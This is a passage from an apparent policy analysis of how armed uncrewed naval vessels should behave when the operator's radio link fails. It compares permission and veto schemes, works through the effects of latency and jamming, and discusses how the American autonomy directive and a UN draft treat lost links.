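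Losing the link has the same effect as breaking the wire to a control aboard a crewed ship, but radio links fail more often, and an enemy can jam them. Suppose the vessel's computer wants to fire and all its other interlocks are satisfied:

| Signal the operator sends | After the link fails |
|---|---|
| Permission that must keep arriving | No shot, once the vessel notices the silence |
| Permission sent once and stored aboard | Shot, and the operator can't cancel it |
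| A veto, only when needed | Shot, even if the operator presses the veto |

A weapon that can fire only while it keeps receiving permission by radio has a dead-man control, and its designers must choose how long the signal can be missing before the link counts as lost. Suppose the operator's console sends one message a second and the link loses one message in 100 at random. If permission lapses after one missing message, it will lapse about 36 times an hour. If it lapses only after three missing messages in a row, it will do so about once in 280 hours, but a gun firing 75 rounds a second could fire about 225 more rounds during those three seconds. Jamming and bad weather can also block many messages in a row, so real interruptions would be more common than this calculation suggests.

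A working link also adds delay. When a geostationary satellite relays the signal, the operator sees the target about a quarter of a second late, and the command to stop takes as long to return. In that half second, the faster missile from the earlier time budget travels more than 400 metres.

The 2012 edition of the American directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that had lost communications from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The current definition suggests the same limit, because a semi-autonomous weapon is supposed to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still finish an attack that the operator ordered before the link failed.

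The 2023 edition of the directive extended the exemption from senior review to operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against equipment such as missiles and drones. Designers could therefore put an automatic gun on an uncrewed vessel without that review, provided an operator supervised it. If the link to the operator fails, nobody can override the gun. On a plain reading, a vessel designed to keep firing after the link fails is no longer operator-supervised and shouldn't qualify for the exemption. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vessels, so the question arises only once a vessel is armed.

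The December UN draft has no separate rule for lost links. Its self-deactivation option makes more sense for an uncrewed vessel than for a crewed ship, since an uncrewed vessel that loses contact with its operator has to make itself safe. A vessel could meet the draft's wording by disabling its weapon three seconds after losing contact or only at the end of a long mission, and those choices give the operator very different amounts of control.

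Navies accept automatic fire from Phalanx largely because waiting could kill the crew. An uncrewed vessel has no one aboard to protect, so a rule that disarms it when the link fails is easier to accept. The rule is harder to accept if the vessel carries the missiles that protect a crewed ship nearby, because an enemy could then remove part of that ship's defence by jamming the link. Putting those missiles under the crewed ship's direct control, over a short link that is harder to jam, would reduce this risk without letting the vessel choose targets alone.
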